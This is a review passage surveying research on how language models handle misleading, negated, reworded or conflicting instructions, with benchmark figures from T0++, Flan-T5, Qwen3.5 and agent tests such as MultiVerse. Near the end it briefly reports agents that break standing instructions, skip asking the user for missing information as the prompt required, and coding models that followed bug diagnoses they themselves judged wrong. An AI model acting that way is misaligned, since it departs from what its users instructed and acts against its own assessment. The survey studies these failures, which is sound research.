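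Some evidence from other tasks suggests that people can follow an instruction that goes against a habit. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on it. Another adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers on 100% of a sample from the first task and 98% from the second. The workers could use the internet, and their answers were collected to check that the intended ones were right, so these figures show that people can do the tasks but not how often they would make mistakes in ordinary conditions.

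Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, gave three 13-year-olds a mixture of ordinary prompts and prompts asking for an incorrect or inappropriate answer. The tasks included completing sentences and answering factual questions. On average, the children scored 31.3 percentage points higher than the best method tried with models. Three children are a very small sample, but the gap is large.

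### How people reinterpret a bad instruction

A person who sees the same odd instruction many times may start to read it differently. Webson and colleagues looked at this in a small pilot with undergraduates, each of whom answered 32 items with a single instruction. After each item, some students were told whether their answer was correct for NLI, regardless of what the instruction asked, while the others got no feedback. Eight students received feedback, spread across five instructions, so the results are closer to case studies than to a measurement.

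Students who saw the irrelevant sentence about zoning did almost as well as the student given a proper instruction, who got every item right. Feedback hardly changed the scores of those who saw the zoning sentence. One of them wrote that it was confusing because it appeared in every question but did not seem relevant. This student had decided to check whether the final statement was consistent with the sentences before it, which is close to a definition of NLI.

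Feedback mattered much more when the instruction asked whether the passage could be paraphrased as the second sentence. A student who got no feedback judged whether the second sentence was a paraphrase and scored much lower on NLI, while another who got feedback quickly switched to checking whether it was correct given the passage. The student with feedback also noticed that "comprehensiveness is not a factor", meaning that the second sentence did not have to cover everything in the passage, which is one of the main differences between entailment and paraphrase.

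Students asked to judge grammar responded in several ways. One used feedback to work out that the real question was whether the statement was true given the passage. Another never settled on a single task, relied on a mix of grammar, content and "a gut reaction", and scored much lower.

Without feedback, students who followed the grammar instruction kept answering "yes" because nearly all the sentences were grammatical. Some began to doubt that the researchers were asking about grammar. One wrote, "I thought that maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement", and chose answers on that basis. Another judged grammar for the first two questions, then switched to judging whether the short sentences were accurate.

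These students did roughly what T0++ did with its grammar template, but they understood the word "grammatical" well enough to see that testing for grammaticality was pointless. So a person can understand an instruction and still do a different task, which means that human behaviour does not give us one fixed standard for judging models.

T0++ could not have followed the same reasoning in the zero-shot test. The students became suspicious only after seeing several grammatical sentences, but T0++ saw each pair without the others. The online participants are a closer comparison because they also saw a single test item with no examples before it. Most of them followed misleading instructions as written.

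Webson and colleagues still doubt that the zero-shot test is the best way to measure what a model can do. They cite Andrew Lampinen, who argued that a bare question gives a model little indication of what kind of text should follow, although instruction tuning reduces this problem. Zero-shot testing is also unusual for people, who get a few practice trials in most psychology experiments.

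## Does the form of a prompt count for more than its meaning?

In some older models, the form of an instruction could matter as much as its meaning. One instruction-tuned model from 2022 did no better with a correct instruction in new words than with a wrong instruction copied from its training data. But it did far worse when a familiar instruction said not to do the task, so meaning still affected its performance. To separate the two influences, researchers have changed the form of prompts while keeping their meaning, and disrupted the meaning while keeping the grammar.

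### New wordings for a correct instruction

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether models could handle correct instructions they had not seen before. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions. The tasks came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors. They compared the students' instructions with instructions from each model's tuning data. They used rank classification, so answering in the wrong format could not lower a model's score.

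The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with equal weight for MMLU and for each of three groups of BIG-bench tasks.

| Model | Instructions seen in training | New instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average drop in this table is 3.8 points, although Sun and colleagues describe it in their text as over five.

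A few tasks account for much of the drop. T0++ lost an average of 11.4 points on the four BIG-bench tasks with two possible answers, mostly because its accuracy on one of them, WinoWhy, fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. It lost an average of about 2 points on the other three. Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on VitaminC, a fact-checking task, but improved slightly at identifying languages. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points.

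New instructions also made scores less predictable. On a task about describing computer code, Flan-T5 11B averaged 83.6% with familiar instructions (standard deviation 1.7 points) and 72.9% with new ones (standard deviation 22.2 points). A user who wrote one reasonable instruction might have got a very good result or a very poor one.

The familiar and new instructions differed in generality as well as wording. The familiar ones were general, such as a request to pick one category for a text, while the students wrote most of theirs for a particular task. The exception was MMLU, for which the students also wrote general instructions, and scores there hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because the new MMLU instructions were closer to the familiar ones. The model's internal representations of them were indeed closer, but across all the instructions, distance from the familiar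 ones only weakly predicted how much scores dropped (*p* = 0.08).

The performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, although including one solved example in the prompt narrowed it slightly. Sun and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for giving different answer probabilities when an instruction was paraphrased. This raised Alpaca 7B's score with new BIG-bench instructions from 42.9% to 46.6%, and Flan-T5 3B's from 51.9% to 53.7%. Some of the sensitivity to wording therefore came from training, and further training could reduce it.

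### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, made a much smaller change. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same MMLU questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4, or I to IV. They told the models to pick the correct option and respond with only its letter, number or Roman numeral. The table gives percentage accuracy for all 20 models and for four of them. Guessing would score 25%.

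| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 42.16 | 63.06 | 32.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.91 | 79.57 | 78.72 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.12 | 72.28 | 71.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.48 | 80.60 | 8.40 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.00 | 63.56 | 0.00 |

The labels made almost no difference to the scores of Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo-2 32B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.6% with numbers as labels, so it could evidently answer most of the questions. It scored far below chance with Roman numerals, which suggests that the errors came from how it gave its answers.

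Lim and Lim accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the correct label. If the right option was "A. Bladder", a model that replied "1" or wrote out the whole option got no credit. Exact matching therefore doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong option from giving the right one in the wrong format.

Lim and Lim's separate count of valid labels on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, suggests that format was a large part of the problem. On average, 98.8% of answers were valid labels when the options had numbers, but only 51.2% were with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals. Many of the invalid answers were ordinary numbers. Counting those as valid raises the averages to about 78% for letters and 73% for Roman numerals.

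On that test, Llama 3.1 70B gave a valid letter for 32% of questions and the correct letter for 25%. About four in five of its valid letters were correct, compared with 53% of its numbers. It may have given letters mainly on easier questions, but there is no sign that letters made it worse at choosing the right answer. Some other MMLU-Pro results contain an error. For example, the paper reports 30.45% accuracy for Phi-3 14B with letters, even though none of its answers were valid letters.

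Lim and Lim also ran the models in 4-bit form, which stores each parameter at low precision to save memory. This can lower a model's performance, including its ability to follow a format. Each model was compressed the same way for all three kinds of label, so compression alone does not explain the differences, though it may have made them larger. They tested the models with 70 billion or more parameters on only about 5% of the questions.

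In a second experiment, they removed the instruction and left the question and options. Across the 17 models tested, average MMLU accuracy fell by 1.87 points when the options were labelled with numbers, 5.71 with letters and 10.84 with Roman numerals. The drop with letters was not statistically significant. With numbers, the models evidently did not need to be told to choose an option, just as T0 could do some NLI under a null template. The larger drops are harder to interpret because the instruction had also asked for only the label, and a model that answered correctly in a full sentence would have scored zero.

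A third experiment kept the instruction but deleted the text of the options, leaving only their labels. A model that obeyed would have to choose a label arbitrarily and would be right about 25% of the time. Average scores were 23.34% with numbers, 13.90% with letters and 12.97% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim see this as evidence that models cannot carry out even a simple instruction. But the scorer would also count a model as failing if it answered the question in words or pointed out that something was missing, and both would be reasonable responses to blank options.

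These experiments show that many models failed to follow a short, clear instruction about format. They are weaker evidence that the labels affected how well the models answered the questions.

### What happens with more forgiving scoring?

If strict scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity, scoring answers by their meaning should reduce it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates per benchmark. They scored the same models both by conventional rules and by having another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

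The difference was greatest for Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rank classification, the conventional method here, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

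The judge's decisions closely matched those of human annotators, so it was probably not just accepting wrong answers. But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. People marked Gemma's answers to 50 hard science questions from another benchmark, GPQA Diamond. For 48% of the questions, Gemma was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

The findings of Hua and colleagues are a reason to be careful with small differences between templates in the T0 experiments, which used the same method. But a scoring problem that hides correct answers can't explain why T0++ scored so well with the grammar template. And a model that gives a number when the prompt asks for a letter has still ignored part of the instruction, even if a judge accepts the number as a correct answer to the question.

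In other tests, changing the option labels had little effect. *MELAC* (2025) compared letters and numbers on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The difference was about 1% for most models and 2% for the largest Qwen model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three recent models on legal questions. Changing the labels shifted accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, and rephrasing the prompt in five ways shifted it by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The large gaps that Lim and Lim found therefore do not occur with every model and scoring method.

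### Rewording in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind, it reports the largest drop from the original score, so its figures describe bad cases rather than average ones. With paraphrased questions, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points, open Qwen and Llama models lost between 0 and 1.2, and GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7.

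Changes that no careful writer would make lowered scores more. Typos, odd spacing and other changes to individual words lowered the models' scores by 6 to 9 points. Adding characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. Punctuation had also affected how well some models learned NLI.

The drop in performance from paraphrasing may be small partly because Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and it may have replaced unusual wording with the kind of language that models handle best. The students who wrote new instructions for Sun and colleagues did not share that tendency.

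Newer models look less reliable when they must pass every prompt in a group of related ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on groups of ten related prompts based on IFEval, and gave credit only when a model passed all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%.

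That drop is smaller than random failures would produce. If GPT-5 failed 4.1% of prompts at random, it would pass ten in a row only about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰), so its failures were evidently concentrated in certain groups of prompts. The related prompts also included changes in meaning, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, so the score measures more than sensitivity to wording.

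None of these results shows whether word choice or grammar matters more. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately for 23 models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure.

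Part of the effect of synonyms probably came from changes in meaning. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the name of his theory, and a student who knew it might well hesitate over the new version. The small effect of sentence structure is easier to interpret, and suggests that these models did not depend heavily on the exact grammar of a question.

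### Same grammar, broken meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) instead kept the grammar of a prompt and broke its meaning. They studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text. The table shows how one works.

| Prompt | Parts of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Where is Paris located? | Adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle | A question about place |
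| Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Broken by one word |
| Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | Nonsense |
| Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same as the first |

"France" is a sensible answer to the first and last prompts. A model that also answers "France" to the second and third may have learned that this sequence of parts of speech goes with questions about countries. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a subject area, or domain, when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

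*P*(template | domain) ≫ *P*(template).

To see whether models learn such links, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The examples came from a database of facts in Wikipedia, each pairing two names under a relation such as country, genre or occupation. They gave each relation its own syntactic template. The training sentence for the country relation was "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]", and the model had to supply the object.

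They then tested each model on five versions of the sentences. In the synonym version, the subject "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" the object. The antonym version substituted words with opposite meanings, and the nonsense version substituted random words, but both kept the same parts of speech. The paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The cross-domain version put a pair of names into a template from a different relation, such as a country and a place in the genre template.

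The table shows the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Trained domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Within the trained domain, antonyms lowered the score no more than synonyms did. Using another relation's template lowered the score by 37 points with antonyms and 51 with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

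The nonsense scores count against a purely grammatical explanation. The nonsense and antonym versions have the same sequence of parts of speech, so they should have scored about the same if that sequence were enough to produce the answer. The antonym version scored 0.93 and the nonsense version scored 0.13. The model also got 84% of the paraphrases right, even though they did not follow the trained sequence. It was using grammar together with other cues, including the words.

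The antonyms also reversed the meaning less than they seem to. In the antonym version of the country sentence, the subject "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the object. Something that lacks a detachment is, if anything, connected, so the sentence means roughly the same as the original, and a model that understood it could still give the original answer.

A more basic problem is that the training sentences never named the relation. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral phrases such as "fundamental association", so only the form of the sentence showed whether the model should name a country or a genre. This in effect taught the model to treat each form as an instruction. When they used a different form with the same pair of names, the model could follow its training and still answer wrongly.

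At least one of their sample answers fits this account. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model the name Catalonia in a template it had learned to complete by saying what kind of thing the subject is. It answered "province", which suits the template, but the expected answer was "Spain". The experiment shows that models can learn to treat grammar and wording as a sign of the task, but not that they prefer this sign when the words state the task plainly.

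### Has the model just memorised the names?

Memorized word pairs can't fully explain the results for the OLMo models that Shaib and colleagues trained. They would be a simpler explanation for the Paris example, since a model that has seen "Paris" and "France" together often enough may give one whenever it sees the other. But Shaib and colleagues reply that such a model should do well with every template, including those from other domains, and in the fine-tuning experiment the scores fell sharply across domains.

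They also looked for the same pattern in models they had not trained, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. They took prompts for two tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. In Sentiment140, the model identifies the sentiment of short messages, and E-SNLI is a version of NLI with three possible answers. The table gives the share of correct answers, first in the domain and then across domains.

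| Version | GPT-4o, sentiment | GPT-4o, NLI | Llama 4, sentiment | Llama 4, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Antonyms | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Nonsense | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.73 |

Shaib and colleagues see signs of a link between syntax and domain in GPT-4o, but they call these results "speculative" because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

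The researchers' definition of a domain is another reason for doubt. They could not see which templates a model had learned for which items, so they counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. Any model that tends to give the same answer to similar prompts will do better on the first group, whether or not it has linked syntax to a domain.

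The samples also seem to have been very small. Llama 4's in-domain sentiment scores are all rounded multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all rounded multiples of one ninth. If each score came from six or nine prompts, one answer could move it by more than ten points.

For NLI, Llama 4's scores hardly changed across domains, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. But a model that did NLI regardless of the template around the texts would also score similarly across domains. GPT-4o may have done this too, since it scored twice as high with nonsense instructions as with synonyms. However, the scorer only searched for the correct label in the model's answer, so a long reply to a confusing prompt could be marked correct for mentioning that label without choosing it.

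### Why a wrong instruction can do less harm than a new wording

A model could do well with a wrong instruction and badly with a correct one in new words, though this seems odd. Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of instruction directly, using Flan-T5 11B on seven BIG-bench datasets. The wrong instructions came from the model's training data and asked for a completely different task with the same kind of answer.

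| Instruction | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Seen in training, for the most similar task | 60.5 |
| Seen in training, for a different task | 57.4 |
| Correct, newly written by students | 56.8 |
| Correct, written by the dataset's designer | 56.4 |
| Random text irrelevant to any task | 39.3 |
| Seen in training, but negated | 30.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the wrong but familiar instructions beat the correct but new ones. But the difference is about one point, which is smaller than the usual variation between instructions of the same kind. The wrong instructions beat the students' instructions on four of the seven datasets and the designers' instructions on three. It is safer to call this a tie, which is still surprising because the wrong instructions don't describe the task.

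One possible explanation is that the model uses the instruction mainly to recognise what kind of exercise it faces, and works out the details from the item itself. Suppose a familiar instruction makes it choose properly among the options 95% of the time, and a new wording does so 80% of the time. When it chooses properly it gets 70% of items right, and otherwise it gets 25% right by luck (the numbers are invented). Its accuracy would be

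0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 68%

with any familiar instruction, including one for the wrong task, and

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 25% = 61%

with a correct instruction in new words. Such a model would be stable when the meaning changed and unstable when the wording changed, for the same reason in both cases.

Familiar wording can't fully explain the results, because the negated instructions stay close to it but gave the lowest average. On a dataset about combinations of concepts, Flan-T5 scored 78.0% with the original instruction, 63.7% with random text and 11.2% with the negated instruction. Unfamiliar wording alone would not lower the score so far below the one for random text. The model seems to have responded to the negation by avoiding the correct answers. On a dataset about what people know and believe, however, it scored slightly higher with the negated instruction than with the original.

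Familiarity with a task also doesn't explain some of T0++'s scores on RTE. Among the misleading templates, T0++ did best with the one about grammar, a task it had not trained on. It scored near chance with the one about sports news, although it had trained on sorting news by topic.

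## Do current models obey an instruction that conflicts with the familiar task?

Large recent models usually drop a familiar task when clearly instructed to do something else. Small models often continue the familiar task, as T0 did, and even leading models sometimes complete a task but break an instruction about how to do it. Models can also follow instructions too readily, as when several coding models followed software bug diagnoses that they labeled wrong when asked separately.

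Most newer tests use instructions that are harder to misread than the misleading templates of 2022. They keep the familiar task and state how the answer should differ from the usual one.

### Asking for wrong answers in 2022

In an early test, Jang and colleagues took one prompt for each of nine datasets from a public prompt library. Each prompt asked for a correct or natural answer, and they rewrote it by hand to ask for an incorrect or unnatural one. For each dataset, they tested models on the same 300 items with both prompts. Larger versions of GPT-3 and of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, did better with the original prompts but worse with the rewritten ones. The average score across the two stayed near 50%.

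A model that ignored the negation would get exactly this average, 50%. If it picks the correct answer for a share *p* of the items under either prompt, it scores *p* with the ordinary prompt and 1 − *p* with the negated one. T0 and InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, also did worse with negated prompts as they got larger. Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores with those prompts but lowered them with the ordinary ones, so the average stayed near 50%.

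### Qwen3.5 models told to change their answers

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a training recipe, so they differ mainly in size. Under an ordinary instruction, they answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether texts were positive or negative, and solved arithmetic word problems. Under a conflicting instruction, they had to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct answer. Each task had three datasets, and each instruction had three wordings.

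The main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR). Let *y* be the correct answer to the original question, *s* the model's answer under the ordinary instruction and *n* its answer under the conflicting one. Then

IFFR = *P*(*n* = *y* | *s* = *y*),

which is the share of items answered correctly under the ordinary instruction that the model still answers "correctly" when told not to.

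On RACE-Middle, a set of 1,436 reading questions for middle-school students, the smallest model got about 1,007 right under the ordinary instruction. When told to choose an incorrect option, it still chose the right one for about 964 of those, so its IFFR was 964/1,007, or 96%. The largest model got about 1,364 right and repeated about 57 of those answers when told to choose an incorrect option, so its IFFR was 4%.

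Leaving out the items that a model gets wrong under the ordinary instruction can substantially lower its measured rate of disobedience. On one sentiment dataset, the 27B model gave the true label for 10% of texts when asked for the opposite. It also misjudged 10% of the texts under the ordinary instruction, and reversing a mistaken judgement produces the true label. Its IFFR on that dataset, which excludes those misjudged texts, was only 2.74%.

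The table gives the IFFR in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option: RACE-Middle | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| Wrong option: ARC-Challenge | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Wrong option: OpenBookQA | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Opposite sentiment: Multi-class Sentiment | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
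| Opposite sentiment: Rotten Tomatoes | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| Opposite sentiment: FinancialPhraseBank | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| Double the answer: MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Double the answer: Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| Double the answer: MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On multiple-choice questions and sentiment tasks, the two smallest models mostly gave the usual answer regardless of the instruction. The largest model gave the usual answer less than 10% of the time on eight of the nine datasets.

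The exception is MultiArith, the word problems Kojima and colleagues had used. The 27B model solved 175 of the 180 problems under the ordinary instruction, but when told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled answer for about 31 of those 175. The 9B model did this for about 7 of the 141 it could solve. The 27B model's results varied with the wording, but given the reported averages and standard deviations, it must have had a higher failure rate than the 9B model under all three wordings.

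### One model, three wordings

Wording mattered most for the middle-sized models. On FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, the 9B model's IFFR averaged 57.29% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Given that average and spread, its IFFR must have been about 6% or less under one wording and about 85% or more under another. Changing the wording therefore took the model from seldom reversing the sentiment to nearly always reversing it.

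The three wordings mean nearly the same thing. The first is to classify the sentiment and return the opposite, the second is to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite label, and the third is to output not the correct label but the incorrect one. The 27B model's IFFR on the same dataset had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points across them, so the choice of wording hardly mattered at that size.

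### What guessing would score

A model that guessed at random would have an IFFR of 25% on questions with four options and 50% on a choice between two sentiment labels, because it would pick the right answer that often by chance. The 9B model's 25% on RACE-Middle could therefore mean that it obeyed on three questions out of four, or that the instruction made it choose at random. Guessing can't explain the results of the smallest models, which gave the right answer far more often than chance, or the largest, which gave it far less often.

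On the arithmetic tasks, a random number almost never matches the right answer, so any mistake lowers the IFFR as much as correct doubling does. Farajidizaji and Raina did not report how often the models actually returned twice the answer. The 2B model's fairly low IFFR on MAWPS, about 24%, may partly reflect bad arithmetic rather than obedience, because the model solved only 40% of those problems under the ordinary instruction. Its IFFR on MultiArith is based on only about 11 problems.

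The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they took the answer from the model's first token, comparing only the permitted letters or labels, as in rank classification. The model therefore had to find the correct answer and change it before writing anything. This makes a two-step task harder, and the failure rates might be lower for models that could reason first.

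### Does it help to reason first?

Reasoning seems to help a good deal when the instruction asks for deliberate mistakes. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 506 questions in English, each with a Chinese version, that go against habits models pick up in training. The eight types include requests for code without comments, sentences with a set number of typos, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Other language models judged the answers, and after some tuning their verdicts matched human experts' 98% of the time.

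The type closest to the Qwen3.5 tests asks for deliberately incorrect answers. In one example, the model gets ten easy questions, such as what people call a baby dog, and must answer exactly five correctly. Another type contains flawed questions, such as a multiple-choice problem about a television factory where none of the options is right, and the model should point out the problem instead of choosing an option. The table gives scores out of 100 on the English questions.

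| Model | All eight types | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.66 | 78.85 | 56.67 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.72 | 75.27 | 60.00 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.16 | 90.32 | 29.63 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 54.22 | 58.42 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.33 | 30.82 | 51.85 |
| Qwen3 235B, instruct | 40.28 | 21.86 | 34.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.42 | 0.00 | 17.78 |

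The thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 37 points higher than the instruct version on deliberately wrong answers. In Chinese the gap was 74 points (94.62 against 20.43). The thinking version may do better partly because it keeps count, since getting exactly five questions out of ten right takes some planning. The Chinese and English questions are translations of each other, so the large difference between the languages is also a reason not to read much into any one score.

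The thinking version did much worse than the instruct version on flawed questions in both languages. Reasoning evidently made the model better at giving wrong answers when asked to, but not at objecting to questions that had no correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues also compared these rankings with those on IFEval, the test of instructions that software can check. The instruct version of Qwen3 235B ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on their own test, so a model can follow common instructions about form and still do badly with unusual ones.

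### When reasoning gets in the way

Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added one, two or three constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, which ranged from primary-school sums to competition questions. The constraints included answering in Chinese, using no commas and ending with a particular phrase. Software checked the answers, and a model got full credit only if it met every constraint, whether or not it solved the problem.

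None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.71% of cases and, on average, 67% of the constraints in a prompt. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-32B met all the constraints in 43.81% of cases, slightly below the 4B model from the same series (44.05%), and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 41.43%.

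Constraints also lowered most models' mathematical accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 71% of the problems without constraints and 64% with them, and a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 60% to 36%. Fu and colleagues found that training models for reasoning tended to make them worse at following instructions, especially when they wrote long chains of reasoning. Limiting the length of these chains helped models follow constraints but made them worse at mathematics. One explanation they offer is that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

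This does not contradict the results for deliberately wrong answers. A constraint about commas or capital letters does not change the reasoning a problem requires, so a model can work through the whole problem and still fail to apply the constraint. An instruction to get five questions wrong does change what the model has to work out. The constraints in these mathematics problems therefore test whether a model follows an extra requirement while doing the familiar task, not whether it can give up the familiar answer.

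### Instructions that change the answer

Some instructions keep the familiar task but add a step. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models on five question-answering datasets. The models had to find the correct option and then follow a simple instruction, such as printing the answer in capitals or backwards, adding one to it if it was a number, or sorting the incorrect options. The study used 13 types of instruction, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

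GPT-4o chose the right option's label for 81% of questions, but the added instructions lowered its accuracy by 29 points on average, a relative drop of 36%. The relative drop was 41% for Llama 3.1 405B and 90% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Even asking for the text of the right option instead of its letter lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points and Qwen2.5 14B's by 20 points. Some models kept giving the letter, much as models in the experiments on option labels gave numbers when the prompt asked for letters.

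Murthy and colleagues tried to separate knowledge errors from instruction errors. They counted an instruction error when a model printed the right answer unchanged, and a knowledge error when it correctly reversed a wrong option. They could classify about 80% of the errors this way, and found that the leading models made few knowledge errors but many instruction errors.

Some instruction errors may come from the difficulty of the instruction rather than from habit. For example, spelling a phrase backwards in alternating capitals is awkward for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters. Items where the added instruction should have no effect are more informative because they remove this difficulty. If the instruction is to add one to a numeric answer and the answer is a word, the model only has to print the word. Leading models still lost 10–15% of their accuracy on most instructions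 of this kind.

### Agents that do the job but break a rule

By late 2026, much of the work people gave to leading models involved using tools. In such work, a model can complete the task and still disobey an instruction. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun et al., 2026) simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to her husband's email and move a family dinner. A standing instruction also tells the agent to text him afterwards and ask him to check his email, so an agent that moves the dinner but sends no text fails.

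The study tested 12 models, including GPT 6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each under five harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The best combination, GPT 6 Astra with the OpenHands harness, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts across all kinds of task.

About half the tasks included extra instructions about how the agent should behave. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent met every requirement of the task itself but broke an extra instruction. Agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. No model had the lowest violation rate in every category. GPT 6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the requirements about clarification, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest violation rate for requirements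 about the order of actions (1.8%).

These rates do not measure how often agents disobey in ordinary use, because the task writers started with tasks that a strong model could complete, then added instructions that made it fail. The 30.6% is also a share of failures, not of all attempts. The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same tasks.

In another set of tasks, finishing the job conflicted with following the prompt. The prompt told the agent to ask the user for any information it could not find in the apps, and essential information was always missing. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without a reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded. GPT 6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, compared with 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

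### Obeying when the options are all wrong

In the failures described so far, models did not follow the instruction. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models follow instructions too readily, using simple questions with only wrong answers as options. In one prompt, the question is 0 + 0, the options are 1 and 4, and the instruction is to "Respond solely with A or B". A model got credit for saying that neither option was right or for giving the correct answer, although both responses break the instruction.

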